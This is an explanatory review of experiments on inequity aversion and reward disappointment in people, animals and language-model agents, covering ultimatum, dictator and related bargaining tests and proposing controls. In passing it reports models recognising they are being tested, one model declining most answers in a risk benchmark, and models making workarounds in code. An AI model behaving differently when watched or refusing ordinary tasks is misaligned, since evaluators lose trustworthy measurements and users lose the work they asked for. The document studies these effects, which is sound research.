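*Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* describes an experiment in which proposers chose between an even split and an 80:20 split in their own favour. Only the responders knew whether they were playing an ultimatum game or an impunity game. Unfair offers were therefore about equally common in both games, and responders had no reason to expect better treatment in one than in the other. They still refused far fewer unfair offers in the impunity game, which the expectation formula can't explain.

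Responders in this experiment also couldn't use a refusal to protest to the proposer, because proposers learned only their total points, after all 48 games. In 2009, Toshio Yamagishi and others had found refusal rates in impunity games comparable to those in ultimatum games. They suggested that Bolton and Zwick had found so few refusals because their instructions didn't use the words "accept" and "reject". The 48-game experiment did use those words, and refusals were still rare. The results may differ because Yamagishi and others controlled which offers responders saw in some of their studies, so participants may have doubted that their choices affected a real person.

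Expectations may still have influenced refusals in the ultimatum game. Some responders wore caps that recorded their brains' electrical activity. Researchers interpret one signal, about a quarter of a second after an offer, as a sign that the offer violated an expectation. The strength of this signal helped predict whether responders who cared about others' payoffs would refuse unfair offers. The signal also differed more between unfair and fair offers in the ultimatum game than in the impunity game.

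One interpretation is that unmet expectations lead people to refuse offers mainly when refusing costs the proposer something, as the model of frustration and anger predicts. But the signal is indirect evidence, and it could reflect a reaction to inequality itself because every unfair offer was also unequal.

### Human versions of the animal task

*No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* cites two experiments published in 2013 as evidence that people respond to social comparison in addition to disappointment. One is the study of children by McAuliffe and colleagues, and the other tested adults.

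In the children's experiment, an experimenter put sweets on two trays. The deciding child, aged four to nine, could pull a green handle to give each child the sweets on their side, or a red handle to tip all the sweets into a middle bowl, where neither child could have them. In the main test of disadvantageous inequity aversion, the experimenter offered the deciding child one sweet and the other child four. A separate group of 98 children faced the same choice alone, knowing that the four sweets would go back in the bag.

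Even when alone, children refused one sweet more often when the other tray held four sweets than when it held one. This resembles reward disappointment or a contrast effect, since nobody else was getting the sweets. Among children aged six to nine, these refusals became less common in later trials, as expected if the children gradually gave up hope of getting four. But children of all ages refused more often when a peer would have received the four sweets, which suggests that social comparison added to the effect.

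McAuliffe and colleagues also tested whether it mattered that a person chose the allocation. For 64 pairs of children, the experimenter chose half of the allocations and a deck of cards determined the rest. The children refused about as often either way. They therefore don't seem to have been reacting to how the experimenter treated them, unlike the chimpanzees that accepted poor food from a machine but often refused it from a person.

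Eight- and nine-year-olds also refused allocations that gave them four sweets and a peer one, but not when they were alone. Disappointment can't easily explain this, because the children were getting the larger amount. The evidence for advantageous inequity aversion is therefore clearer here than the evidence for the disadvantageous kind.

Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016) found in *Young children, but not chimpanzees, are averse to disadvantageous and advantageous inequities* that young children reacted to unequal shares when they had a partner, but not when they did the task alone. Nine chimpanzees behaved the same in both versions.

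The adults in the other 2013 experiment worked for food by pressing a bicycle pump. They were less willing to work for a poorer reward even when alone, and the effect was stronger with a partner present. Bem, Pokarowski and Meyrand used the same procedure and describe it in *Do Altruists Like Equity?* (2019). A computer screen showed how many sweets the participant and the partner would each get, and the participant had five seconds to press the pump. If the participant didn't press it, neither person got anything. After 64 of these choices, the partner left and the participant did the task again alone.

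Bem and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their statistical model implies that participants' odds of accepting one sweet for themselves and six for the other side were about 60% lower when a partner would get the six than when nobody would. Participants always did the session without a partner second, when they were more tired and should have accepted less often, so the order of the sessions probably doesn't explain the difference.

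Unlike animals in token exchange, people in these two tasks could reduce their partner's payoff. A child who pulled the red handle took four sweets away from a peer, and an adult who left the pump alone denied the partner a reward. This ability could explain people's stronger reaction to a partner.

Hachiga, Silberberg and colleagues (2009), in *Humans (Homo sapiens) fail to show an inequity effect*, used a task closer to the one given to animals. Participants earned 0.5 yen for each number seven they marked on a computer screen, and could stop whenever they liked. Stopping did not affect the earnings of the person beside them, who was working with the experimenters. When the experimenter simply announced that this person would earn 1 yen per mark, participants worked as long as they did when pay was equal.

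In a second experiment, each person clicked on a display that switched rapidly between 0.5 and 1 yen, and the number it stopped on seemed to set their pay. The experimenters had rigged the display so that the participant always got 0.5 yen. This time participants quit sooner if the other person got 1 yen than if both got 0.5. Hachiga and colleagues conclude that people may react to unequal pay only when they feel some control over it or responsibility for it.

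The second experiment helps separate inequality from expectation. Participants in both conditions had seen that they might get 1 yen and then got 0.5, so they should have been equally disappointed with their own draw. This suggests that the peer's better result caused the difference between the conditions.

Bem and colleagues found the same thing with a different task, in which 48 people wearing a ski glove put small beads into tubes to earn food. Each person drew a ticket for a pay rate of 1 or 5, but the draw was rigged so that everyone got a 1. They then heard what a peer had drawn and watched the peer work on video. People worked for an average of 29 minutes when the peer had also drawn a 1, and 17 minutes when the peer had drawn a 5 (p = 0.008).

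Participants already knew their own rate when the peer's was drawn, so the draw could not change the rate they expected. Reward disappointment therefore does not easily explain why they quit sooner. A contrast effect is still possible, because a peer's success keeps the higher rate in view and may make the lower one seem worse. Ruling this out would require another condition in which the higher rate was just as prominent but nobody earned it.

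## What do existing tests of AI agents show?

Published tests show that some language models refuse low offers, or say they would, and that some give up their own points to change their standing relative to another party. The reasons are much less clear. The ultimatum tests show the model what each side would get but neither set nor measure the offer it expects, so either inequity aversion or reward disappointment can explain a refusal.

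### The lowest share a model would accept

Araujo and Uhlig asked each of six models for the lowest share it would accept of sums ranging from $10 to $10,000. The proposer was either a human or another AI, and the model either played for itself or advised a human responder. The researchers repeated the question 50 times for every combination of sum and players. In separate runs, the same models made offers.

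| Model | Average minimum | Average offer as proposer | Change in minimum if the proposer is human, not AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% | 7.5% | +0.4 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 44.1% | −14.9 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.8% | 23.2% | −2.8 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 16.5% | 33.1% | +6.5 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.3% | 67.9% | +12.8 points |
| Mistral 7B | 46.7% | 62.3% | +1.7 points |

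GPT-5 mini would accept almost any offer, which leaves almost no rejections for inequity aversion or reward disappointment to explain. Among the six models, those that offered more also tended to demand more. They may treat generous offers as normal and so expect to receive them, or they may apply the same fairness rule when making and receiving offers. With only six models, the pattern might also be chance.

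The minimum share that these models would accept also depended on the size of the sum. DeepSeek's minimum fell by about 7 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the sum, and Gemma's by about 6. Llama 3.3's minimum rose with the sum when it played for itself against another AI. Araujo and Uhlig's regression implies that it demanded about 2% of 10 dollars but 53% of 10,000. A constant α predicts the same minimum share at every sum, so it fits none of these three models. Expectations could fit all of them if the models expect different shares of small and large sums, but nobody has checked this by asking them for a forecast.

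### An AI proposer is not a machine distributor

The AI proposer in Araujo and Uhlig's prompts chooses the split and keeps the rest, as a human proposer would. So replacing a human proposer with an AI is not equivalent to the machine control in the chimpanzee and macaque experiments, where the machine had no choice about what to give and kept nothing.

A responder that compares only payoffs should set the same minimum for a human proposer as for an AI. Four of the six models changed their minimum by more than 2 points. DeepSeek and Llama 3.2 set a higher minimum for a human, which fits social disappointment if they treat a human as more responsible for a poor offer. Gemma and Llama 3.3 set a higher minimum for an AI, which does not fit that explanation.

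The models may also expect different offers from humans and AIs. Their own offers may be a rough guide to those expectations. Llama 3.3 offered 72 percentage points more when it proposed for itself than when it advised a human proposer, so it might expect other AIs to be generous, and it did demand more from them. The same reasoning fails for DeepSeek and Llama 3.2, which also offered more when proposing for themselves, by 13 and 5 points, but demanded less from an AI.

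Asking the agents directly what offer they expected would have given much better evidence. To test social disappointment, the experiment would also have needed a proposer with no choice, such as the random device Sally Blount used with people. No prompt mentioned what other responders were getting, so the results don't show how agents react to comparison with a peer.

### Stated minimums and actual offers

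Other recent tests use much the same question. *BehaviorBench* (2026) tells the model it is the responder in a 100-dollar game and asks for the smallest amount it would accept. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) asks for the minimum as a whole number.

An AI agent that names its minimum acceptable offer in advance is describing a plan, because it hasn't received an offer yet. In Battigalli and colleagues' model, a player becomes frustrated when it learns that it can no longer get what it expected. An agent that fits this model could name a low minimum and still refuse a higher offer when it arrives. A test for disappointment should therefore present actual offers.

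The prompt in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) states how many of the 100 tokens the proposer is offering and how many it would keep, and the model must accept or reject the offer. The model can calculate the gap between the two shares, but it isn't told what proposers usually offer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also varies the size of the pot and tests every whole-number offer below half of it, so 3 dollars can be almost half of one pot and a small part of another. But if the model expects offers to scale with the pot, inequity aversion and reward disappointment still predict the same choices.

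With newer models, experimenters also have to check whether a model is rejecting the offer or declining to answer. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), which tested choices between sure amounts and gambles rather than bargaining, left Claude Opus 5.5 out of its main analysis because the model so often declined to answer. In one task, it declined 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did. In a bargaining test, a script that recorded every answer other than "accept" as a rejection would mistake such responses for an aversion to low offers.

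### Turning a threshold into an α

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) reports inequity aversion in Gemma-7B, although the model refused hardly any offers. The researchers had it play the ultimatum game with pots of 2 to 10 and whole-number offers, and repeated each set-up 100 times. They calculated α from the lowest offer that the model accepted more than half the time.

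Gemma's threshold was close to 1, the smallest positive offer possible, and Corazzini and colleagues say that the model accepts any positive offer. This conflicts with the α of about 0.454 that they report. Accepting 1 from a pot of 10 is worth 1 − 8α, so the α of an agent that accepts it is at most 0.125 and may well be 0. An agent with an α of 0.454 would refuse offers of 1 and 2.

Small pots make the estimate worse. Accepting an offer of 1 from a pot of 3 shows only that α is at most 1. In a pot of 2, an offer of 1 is an equal split, so accepting it shows nothing about α.

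Corazzini and colleagues call their estimate for Gemma substantially lower than human values, which they put at 0.6 to 1.0, but it is almost the same as Nunnari and Pozzi's human average of 0.467. Depending on the comparison, a reader could conclude that Gemma is unusually tolerant of inequality or that it is typically human, when its choices are those of a responder that would take any money it could get.

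Testing more closely spaced offers would give a more precise threshold, but the estimate of α would still include any effect of expectations on that threshold, as the human estimates do.

### When refusing pays 40

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested whether models' thresholds respond to payoffs at all. He had 12 open-weight models play several games. In the ultimatum game, the same model played both proposer and responder, so a model that always offered half would never have had to answer a low offer. He therefore also gave responders nine fixed offers between 10 and 50 points out of 100, with 20 games for each offer.

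He also ran a version in which refusing gave the responder 40 points instead of nothing. A responder that cares only about its own points should accept every scheduled offer in the ordinary game but refuse those below 40 in the altered version.

The only model with reasoning training was also the only one to put its threshold where the new payment required. Two other models moved theirs part of the way, two moved theirs in the wrong direction, and three had no threshold in either version. Another had a threshold only in the altered version, and put it where people typically do instead of at 40.

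Under both explanations, the threshold is the offer at which accepting and refusing are equally good, so making refusal more attractive should raise it. When a model's threshold falls instead, neither α nor γ describes its choices. A partial rise is easier to explain, because if the proposer gets nothing after a refusal, the responder ends up 40 points ahead, and a responder with advantageous inequity aversion would value that outcome at less than 40 points.

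Even if a model responded sensibly to the altered payment, its response would fit both explanations equally well. An agent with an α of 0.5 that doesn't mind being ahead would raise its threshold from 25 to 45, and so would an agent with a γ of 1 that expects 50. The altered payment is still a useful check because it shows which models weigh accepting against refusing.

### What dictators can and can't show

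In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) instead had ten open-weight models choose how much of a pot to offer another player, in a version of the dictator game. If the other player refused, the model kept everything, so it had no financial reason to offer anything.

In a dictator game, the dictator chooses its own share, so it receives no offer that could fall short of what it expected. Reward disappointment therefore can't explain why a model gives away half of a pot it could have kept. Most of the models offered close to half in at least some versions of the prompt, but Gemma 3 consistently offered nothing and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little.

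However, a generous dictator is avoiding being ahead, while a responder who refuses a low offer is behind. Cook and colleagues estimated both kinds of inequity aversion for nine models. After conversion from logarithms, β, which is Fehr and Schmidt's measure of aversion to being ahead, was between 1.5 and 3.7 for eight models and 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick. Cook and colleagues conclude that nearly all the models are more averse to inequality than people usually are.

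The sizes of these estimates are easy to overinterpret. Each dollar that a dictator gives away costs it one dollar and narrows the gap by two, so any β above 0.5 makes an equal split the best choice. Models with β values of 1.5 and 3.7 should therefore both offer half. Their estimates differ because their answers cluster more or less tightly around that split.

The game is even less informative about α, the parameter that governs refusals. A dictator falls behind only by giving away more than half, which neither a selfish nor an inequity-averse dictator would do. Cook and colleagues estimated values of α from 1.1 to 3.3, which would mean that the models refuse any ultimatum offer below about 34 to 43% of the pot. They did not test whether the models refuse such offers.

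The generosity also depended on the model's role. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended offering about 1% when it advised "Player A", but offered about 44% when it played as Player A. Llama 4 Scout showed a similar increase, from 1% to 45%. An agent that bargains for a user is somewhere between these roles, so it's unclear which figure would apply.

Cook and colleagues then disguised the game as a currency trade. A trader with a position worth 100,000 dollars decides how large a discount to offer a buyer, and gets the full market price if the buyer declines. The trader faces the same payoffs as the dictator, but the models' offers moved towards zero, and those of both Llama 4 models fell to zero. The shifts were strongest in versions that implied more anonymity or made the division of a pot more abstract.

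If the models cared about the payoffs themselves, changing the story should have made little difference. The result suggests that much of their apparent inequity aversion depends on recognising the task as sharing or as a familiar experiment. Real price negotiations look more like the currency trade than the dictator game, so an agent that splits 100 dollars evenly in a test may show no concern for an equal split when it haggles over a used bicycle.

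Offers in the ultimatum game are harder to interpret, because a proposer may be generous only to avoid a refusal. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) had ten models make offers in both games, with stakes from 20 to 200,000 rupees. Five models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, offered more in the ultimatum game, where the other player could refuse. The other five, including GPT-4o, gave more in the dictator game. The risk of refusal therefore explains some of the generosity of some models. This casts doubt on the β of 0.542 that Corazzini and colleagues calculated for Gemma-7B from its ultimatum offers. Polachek and colleagues didn't test models as responders, so their results don't show which offers the models would refuse.

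### Ten rounds of falling offers

Repeated play lets an agent form expectations from experience. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues (2025) had 300 pairs of language-model agents play ten rounds of the ultimatum game. Each agent had a profile drawn from the World Values Survey, with details such as age, occupation and income.

The average offer fell from 40.0 out of 100 in the first round to 26.9 in the last. Refusals rose through the middle rounds to a peak of 19.0% in round 7, then dropped to around 2%. Guan and colleagues present this as evidence of human-like bounded rationality.

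Falling expectations could produce this pattern. Responders who at first expect about 40 would refuse more often as offers drop below that. After several rounds they would expect less, and the same low offers would no longer fall short of their expectations. Under the expectation formula with a γ of 1, the acceptance threshold is half the expected offer, so it would be 20 for a responder that expects 40 and about 13 for one that expects 26.9. Responders would then reject an offer of 17 early on and accept it at the end.

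Inequity aversion also fits the averages if proposers learn. A proposer can raise its next offer after a refusal and lower it after an acceptance. Even if each responder had a fixed α, refusals would then peak while proposers were searching for the lowest offer their partners would accept, and disappear once they had found it. If the offers had been random, with the same fixed α, refusals should have stayed high while offers were low.

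A responder that cares only about its total income might also behave like this. Refusing in round 5 can be worthwhile if it leads to better offers in later rounds. Round 10 is the last round, so refusing then only loses money.

Individual responders' choices could narrow down the explanations. If a responder refused 30 in round 5 and accepted 25 in round 10, its threshold must have fallen, which a fixed α can't explain, however much the proposer learned. Falling expectations or the approaching end of the game could still explain it. Guan and colleagues report averages for each round and refusal rates by offer size pooled across rounds, but neither shows whether any responder's threshold changed.

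### Giving up points to hold a peer back

*neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) tested how eight models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, responded to comparison with a peer. Each model chose among four options that gave points to itself and to another model. It could revise its choice after being told whether it was ahead or behind, and again after being shown what the peer had supposedly chosen. Some models gave up points to reduce the peer's advantage, while others maximised their own total.

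One set of options shows what such a sacrifice can mean:

| Option | Own points | Peer's points | Own lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| D | −1 | −6 | 5 |

As in a dictator game, the model picks its own payoff from a list it can see in full, so disappointment doesn't easily explain why it would give up a point. Choosing B over A fits inequity aversion if α is above 0.5 and the model doesn't mind being ahead. But by choosing C or D, the model gives up more points only to widen a lead it already has with B. A player with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences would never choose either, while a player who wanted to win by as much as possible would choose D.

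Ramamoorthy and colleagues' envy score doesn't distinguish these motives, because part of it rises with the size of the model's lead. The instructions also describe the task as an evaluation worth 100 points, and later messages indicate whether the model is leading or lagging, so a model could reasonably treat beating the other model as its task. The experiment is good evidence that some models respond to relative payoffs, but weaker evidence that they are averse to inequity.

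*Outraged AI* (2025) let models and people pay to punish unequal splits. The models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing were 11.7 times as high for o3-mini as for people, and 44.9 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more as the split became more unequal. Among the models, punishment jumped between 15:15 and 16:14, then stayed high and fairly level up to 20:10. Fehr and Schmidt's penalty for inequality is five times as large at 20:10 as at 16:14, so it doesn't describe this pattern well. The models chose more as if any unequal split called for punishment.

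### Unequal pay for the same work

Hall, Imas and Nguyen describe the closest AI counterpart to the animal experiments in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (Free Systems). They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each agent played "Worker C" in a team of four and had to summarise a technical document.

For half the agents, the manager accepted the work quickly and gave clear feedback. For the rest, it rejected adequate work over five or six rounds without explaining what was wrong. After the task, the agents learned whether the team's credits had been split equally, by performance, by a coin flip, or in favour of a human-operated system. The experimenters also varied the manager's tone and whether the agents were told that poor performers might be replaced. Every agent then answered a survey of political attitudes on a scale from 1 to 7.

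Pay made no big difference to the answers, but agents that had gone through repeated rejection were more likely to question the legitimacy of the system. The shift was only about 2 to 5% of the scale. It was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 0.6 standard deviations.

As in the token-exchange task, the agent works alongside peers and can compare its reward with theirs. Equal pay corresponds to the condition in which both monkeys get cucumber. The coin flip creates inequality that the manager didn't choose, a control that most animal experiments lack. The deck of cards played the same role in McAuliffe and colleagues' experiment with children.

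But the agents learned about their pay only after finishing the work and, unlike the monkeys, couldn't turn it down. An agent that gives the same survey answers under equal and unequal pay might still refuse an unequal offer if it could. The experiment also didn't tell agents what pay to expect. To separate inequity aversion from disappointment, it would need to set that expectation and keep Worker C's pay constant while changing what the others got.

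The effect of rejection looks more like disappointment than inequity aversion. An agent that hands in adequate work presumably expects the manager to accept it, and that expectation doesn't involve a comparison with other workers. The effect could equally be social disappointment, since the manager could have accepted the work or explained the problem. The rejected agents also did more rounds of work, which might have affected their answers regardless of what they expected.

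A smaller follow-up gives weak evidence against the disappointment explanation. Agents wrote notes for future instances of themselves, and a new group read these notes before getting the easier treatment. Those who read notes from the repeatedly rejected agents still expressed more radical attitudes. If they had been comparing their treatment with what the notes led them to expect, they should have been pleasantly surprised. However, they may have picked up their attitudes from the notes.

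### Changing what an AI agent expects

No published bargaining test seems to vary the offer that an AI responder expects while holding the actual offer constant. A second experiment by Cook and colleagues, on job search, comes close. The model plays an unemployed worker who receives a wage offer each day and can accept it permanently or keep collecting benefits. The prompt gives the average and spread of wage offers, which Cook and colleagues changed between experiments.

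The prompt doesn't include the employer's earnings, so the model has no gap between the two parties' earnings to react to. If it refuses a given wage more often when the average is higher, its expectations are affecting its choice. But refusing brings a new offer the next day, and the model's instructions are to maximise its lifetime income, so a high average is also a good reason to wait. Cook and colleagues used these choices to estimate the models' patience, and found the choices harder to reconcile with stable preferences than those in the dictator game.

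*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also uses a game in which other parties' gains are hidden. The researchers gave it to 216 people and to agents based on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Three players trade coloured chips. They all value green chips at 50 cents, but each has private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and a dollar. A player who receives an offer therefore knows what they would gain, but can only guess what the proposer would gain.

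The language models accepted most offers, and with three colours of chip GPT-4o captured about as much of the possible gain as people did, 62% compared with 59%. A refusal in this game would be harder to attribute to inequity aversion than a refusal in the ultimatum game, where the responder sees both shares. Players have more information on which to base their expectations, because they can all see the earlier proposals and trades. But the players create that history themselves, so a model that makes modest, easily accepted proposals also shapes what its other copies come to expect.

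## What else could make a language model refuse an offer?

A language model's training data probably included descriptions of the experiment in which capuchins refused cucumber. The model also follows instructions, reacts to small changes in prompt layout and sometimes detects that it is being tested. All of these can produce refusals that look like inequity aversion or reward disappointment, and animal researchers had no reason to design controls for them. A model's explanation of a refusal is only moderately reliable, so changing the prompt and checking whether the refusals change gives better evidence.

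### Copying what people do

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested whether language models become loss averse after reading about loss aversion, the human bias of giving a loss more weight than an equal gain. The usual measure of loss aversion, λ (lambda), is 1 if losses and gains count equally and 2 if losses count double.

The researchers offered GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B a series of coin tosses, each with a possible win of 6 dollars and a different possible loss. Some sessions began with an invented experiment in which most people refused a toss that could win them 6 dollars or lose them 5. Others began with one in which most people accepted a toss that could win or lose them 6. In a separate study, sessions began with the abstract of a real meta-analysis of loss aversion. Each condition had 100 sessions per model.

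| What the model read first | λ in GPT-4o's choices | λ in Qwen's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Invented experiment, loss-averse people | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| Invented experiment, people who accepted most tosses | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| Abstract reporting a λ of 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Abstract reporting a λ of 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

The more loss-averse the people described in the abstract were, the more loss-averse the models became. The invented experiment had about the same influence whether it described 43 people or 10,583. The models copied loss aversion even when the abstract called it a bias. Without any abstract, GPT-4o's loss-aversion coefficient (λ) was 1.09.

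The prompts with abstracts included an instruction to answer using only the information provided, which could explain part of that result. Yechiam and Tarabeih describe no such instruction for the invented experiments, which also changed the models' choices. But in both cases the report was in the prompt, so the studies don't show that a model copies results that appeared only in its training data, though that seems likely.

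Copying also affects play in the ultimatum game itself. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* reports an experiment in which Llama 3.3 70B received six worked examples of a responder's reasoning and choices, with different offers from those in the test. Varying how many examples ended in acceptance moved the model's acceptance threshold between about 10 and 40 tokens out of 100.

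Any experiment that sets a model's forecast by describing what people do also risks changing what the model infers about people's preferences or standards. In another of Yechiam and Tarabeih's studies, models read that two currencies had equal value and that people preferred 12 units of one to 11 of the other. That choice doesn't show that people like the currency itself, since 12 is more than 11, but the models went on to favour it. A model that reads "proposers usually offer half" might similarly infer that people consider half the right amount, and refuse lower offers for that reason.

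One control would give the same forecast for a random device whose offers average half the pot. If a high forecast still led to more refusals, copying a human norm would be a less likely cause. The prompt should also not mention how other responders reacted.

Yechiam and Tarabeih found that GPT-4o copied less when it decided on all the coin tosses together instead of one at a time. Showing a responder several offers together might also reduce copying, but it would let the responder compare the offers, which could create a contrast effect.

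### Recognising a famous game

The ultimatum game and the capuchin experiment are widely described in text, so a model given a similar set-up may repeat the well-known result. A model that had learned that people refuse less than about 30% of the pot would refuse low offers whatever it had forecast, as an inequity-averse agent would. Unlike that agent, it might also refuse them in an impunity design. A model could also imitate reward disappointment if it had learned the results of the human experiments on expectations.

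Qwen3-32B was the model in Bin Tareaf's test that had a threshold only when refusing paid 40 points. Its threshold was about 30, so it accepted offers of 33 and 37, which were 7 and 3 points less than it would have got by refusing. Bin Tareaf calls this a memorised boundary, because people's threshold is conventionally put at about a third of the pot. That may be right, but recall should have been easiest in the ordinary game, where the model didn't show the human threshold. Another possible explanation is that the model adjusted only partly to the new payment for refusing.

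The same model showed a clearer sign of recall in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. People often stop cooperating in the last round. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always the better choice. The model cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds.

Asking models whether they recognise a game is not an adequate check, because when Bin Tareaf did this in separate sessions, the answers didn't predict how the models behaved. A better control changes the story and the payoffs so that neither formula predicts the published answer. The offers also have to fall where the predictions differ. If refusing pays 40, a remembered threshold of 30 and a calculated threshold of 40 imply different choices only for offers between 30 and 40.

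### Preferences that change with the layout

Even a model that isn't recalling anything may lack a preference stable enough to measure precisely. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investment portfolios described by expected return and risk, answering with a single letter.

When the two portfolios were identical, most models strongly favoured one of the letters. On an index where 1 means the model treated them equally, nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1. Adding a third, plainly worse portfolio also changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. On that test, where 1 would mean no change, scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B.

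The models' rankings were much more stable. They consistently preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and they rarely preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength isn't, and that this instability is visible only when the model is close to indifferent.

Bargaining tests have to include offers that the model is nearly indifferent about, because its acceptance threshold lies there. Suppose that listing "reject" before "accept" multiplies the odds of a refusal by 2.7. A model that would otherwise refuse an offer 2% of the time would refuse it 5% of the time, which hardly matters. But a model that was indifferent would refuse 73% of the time instead of 50%. An experimenter who changed the order between conditions could mistake the extra refusals for inequity aversion.

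Buchanan and Foster presented each pair of portfolios twice, with the positions swapped, and combined the two results so that the preference for a position cancelled out. A bargaining test can do the same with "accept" and "reject". This control matters because just swapping the order of two actions lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points in Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma.

Swapping positions doesn't control for the effect of extra information. A sentence about a peer's deal adds another figure to the prompt, which could shift the odds of refusal much as the irrelevant portfolio did. The control needs a sentence of similar length with the same figure but no peer who receives the money. The experimenter should also vary the wording, as in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), which compares neutral, moral and risk-related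 descriptions of the same payoffs. Running one prompt a thousand times gives a precise refusal rate for that prompt but doesn't show that a small difference would persist if the wording changed.

Buchanan and Foster's models did not reason before answering. Models that do may choose more consistently, as *Sparks of Rationality* reports for models with reasoning switched on.

### Induced mood

*Sparks of Rationality* also tested whether sadness and disgust make models refuse more ultimatum offers, as they do in people. The researchers induced each emotion by asking the model to simulate it or by adding a pattern associated with that emotion to the model's internal activity. "Mood" here means only the changes produced by these two methods.

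Both emotions made most of the models refuse more often. Tak and colleagues, who ran the study, suggest this may be because the ultimatum game is so widely studied that training data covers how emotion affects it. This explanation fits the prompted emotions particularly well, because models with reasoning switched on treated the emotion as something to take into account. In one of the paper's examples, a model avoids a gamble because it reasons that the user wants it to show fear.

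Adding a pattern to a model's internal activity doesn't involve asking it to act out an emotion, although the effects were generally smaller and less reliable. Training data could still explain them if the pattern represents the idea of sadness and the model has learned to associate sadness with refusing. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's summary suggests that strengthening the representations of calm could make a model less likely to write poor-quality workarounds in code. So the tone of a conversation might affect an agent's choices even if nobody asks it to act out an emotion.

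A rude counterpart or a discouraging history could raise refusals even if the agent's forecast and the gap between the parties' payoffs stayed the same. An experimenter can check for this by adding equally gloomy text unrelated to the offer. If that text raises refusals as much as a disappointing offer does, mood is a serious rival explanation. High and low forecasts should also use the same neutral wording, with only the number changed.

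### Refusing in order to get more

Refusing a first offer is normal in haggling, so a model may refuse because it expects a better one. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* gives some reason to suspect this. The study used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, each with a short description of the text that activates it. When Llama 3.3 played the responder in an ultimatum game, one of its three most active features was "Formal offer and counteroffer language in negotiations". That doesn't prove the feature affected the choice, but the model may have represented a single final offer as part of a negotiation.

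An agent might also refuse an offer as a tactic to get a better one, and such refusals are hard to distinguish from those caused by inequity aversion or reward disappointment. A bigger pot gives the counterpart more room to improve its offer, so a haggling agent would demand more, as an inequity-averse agent would. In an impunity design, the counterpart keeps its share even if the agent refuses. Both agents would then accept, because refusing would put no pressure on the counterpart and would widen the gap between their payoffs.

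A model might also refuse an offer because it hopes for a better one. Such refusals become more common as the forecast offer rises, as do refusals caused by reward disappointment, so the prompt has to rule out counteroffers and later meetings. The experimenter can then ask the model, in a separate session, what happens after a refusal. If it answers "the parties continue negotiating", it hasn't understood the game, and its refusals are weak evidence of either inequity aversion or reward disappointment.

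### Following a role or serving the user

An agent might refuse 30 dollars because it believes its user would want it to. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which models rejected low offers in ultimatum games unless they were explicitly instructed to act as purely rational maximisers. If an instruction can remove the refusals, the models may have refused because they guessed that they were supposed to.

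But a person who really dislikes unequal splits could follow the same instruction, so obedience doesn't prove that the model had no such preference beforehand. Instructing a model to maximise its payoff may also remove the behaviour the experimenter wants to explain.

Small changes to a model's assigned role can have large effects. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Llama 3.3 chose between a certain 50 tokens and an even chance of a larger or smaller prize. Describing the model as "barely risky" changed nothing, but "slightly risky" made it gamble for prizes as small as 20 to 25 tokens, even though it would get less by winning than by taking the certain amount. In Bin Tareaf's experiments, two models stopped cooperating when given a self-interested persona.

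The main danger in testing for reward disappointment is that an agent will treat a forecast as a target. If the agent is told that the counterpart usually offers 50, it may infer that its user wants about 50 and would be unhappy with 30. It would then refuse more often as the forecast rose, but only because it was following what it took to be its user's wishes.

An experimenter could give the agent the same forecast with and without a statement that the user prefers any positive amount to nothing. If the forecast affects refusals only when this statement is missing, the agent was probably treating the forecast as guidance. If the forecast still affects refusals when the statement is present, that explanation is much less plausible.

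### Noticing the test

Models sometimes recognise that they are in an experiment. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) presented a series of scenarios to several characters played by language models. A sceptical character described the questions as a "lightning round" and asked whether the evaluator was "cataloging my ethical framework". Such comments became more frequent as the conversation went on. Each character answered each question only once, so these examples don't establish reliable rates, but they suggest that whether a model recognises a test depends partly on the role it is playing.

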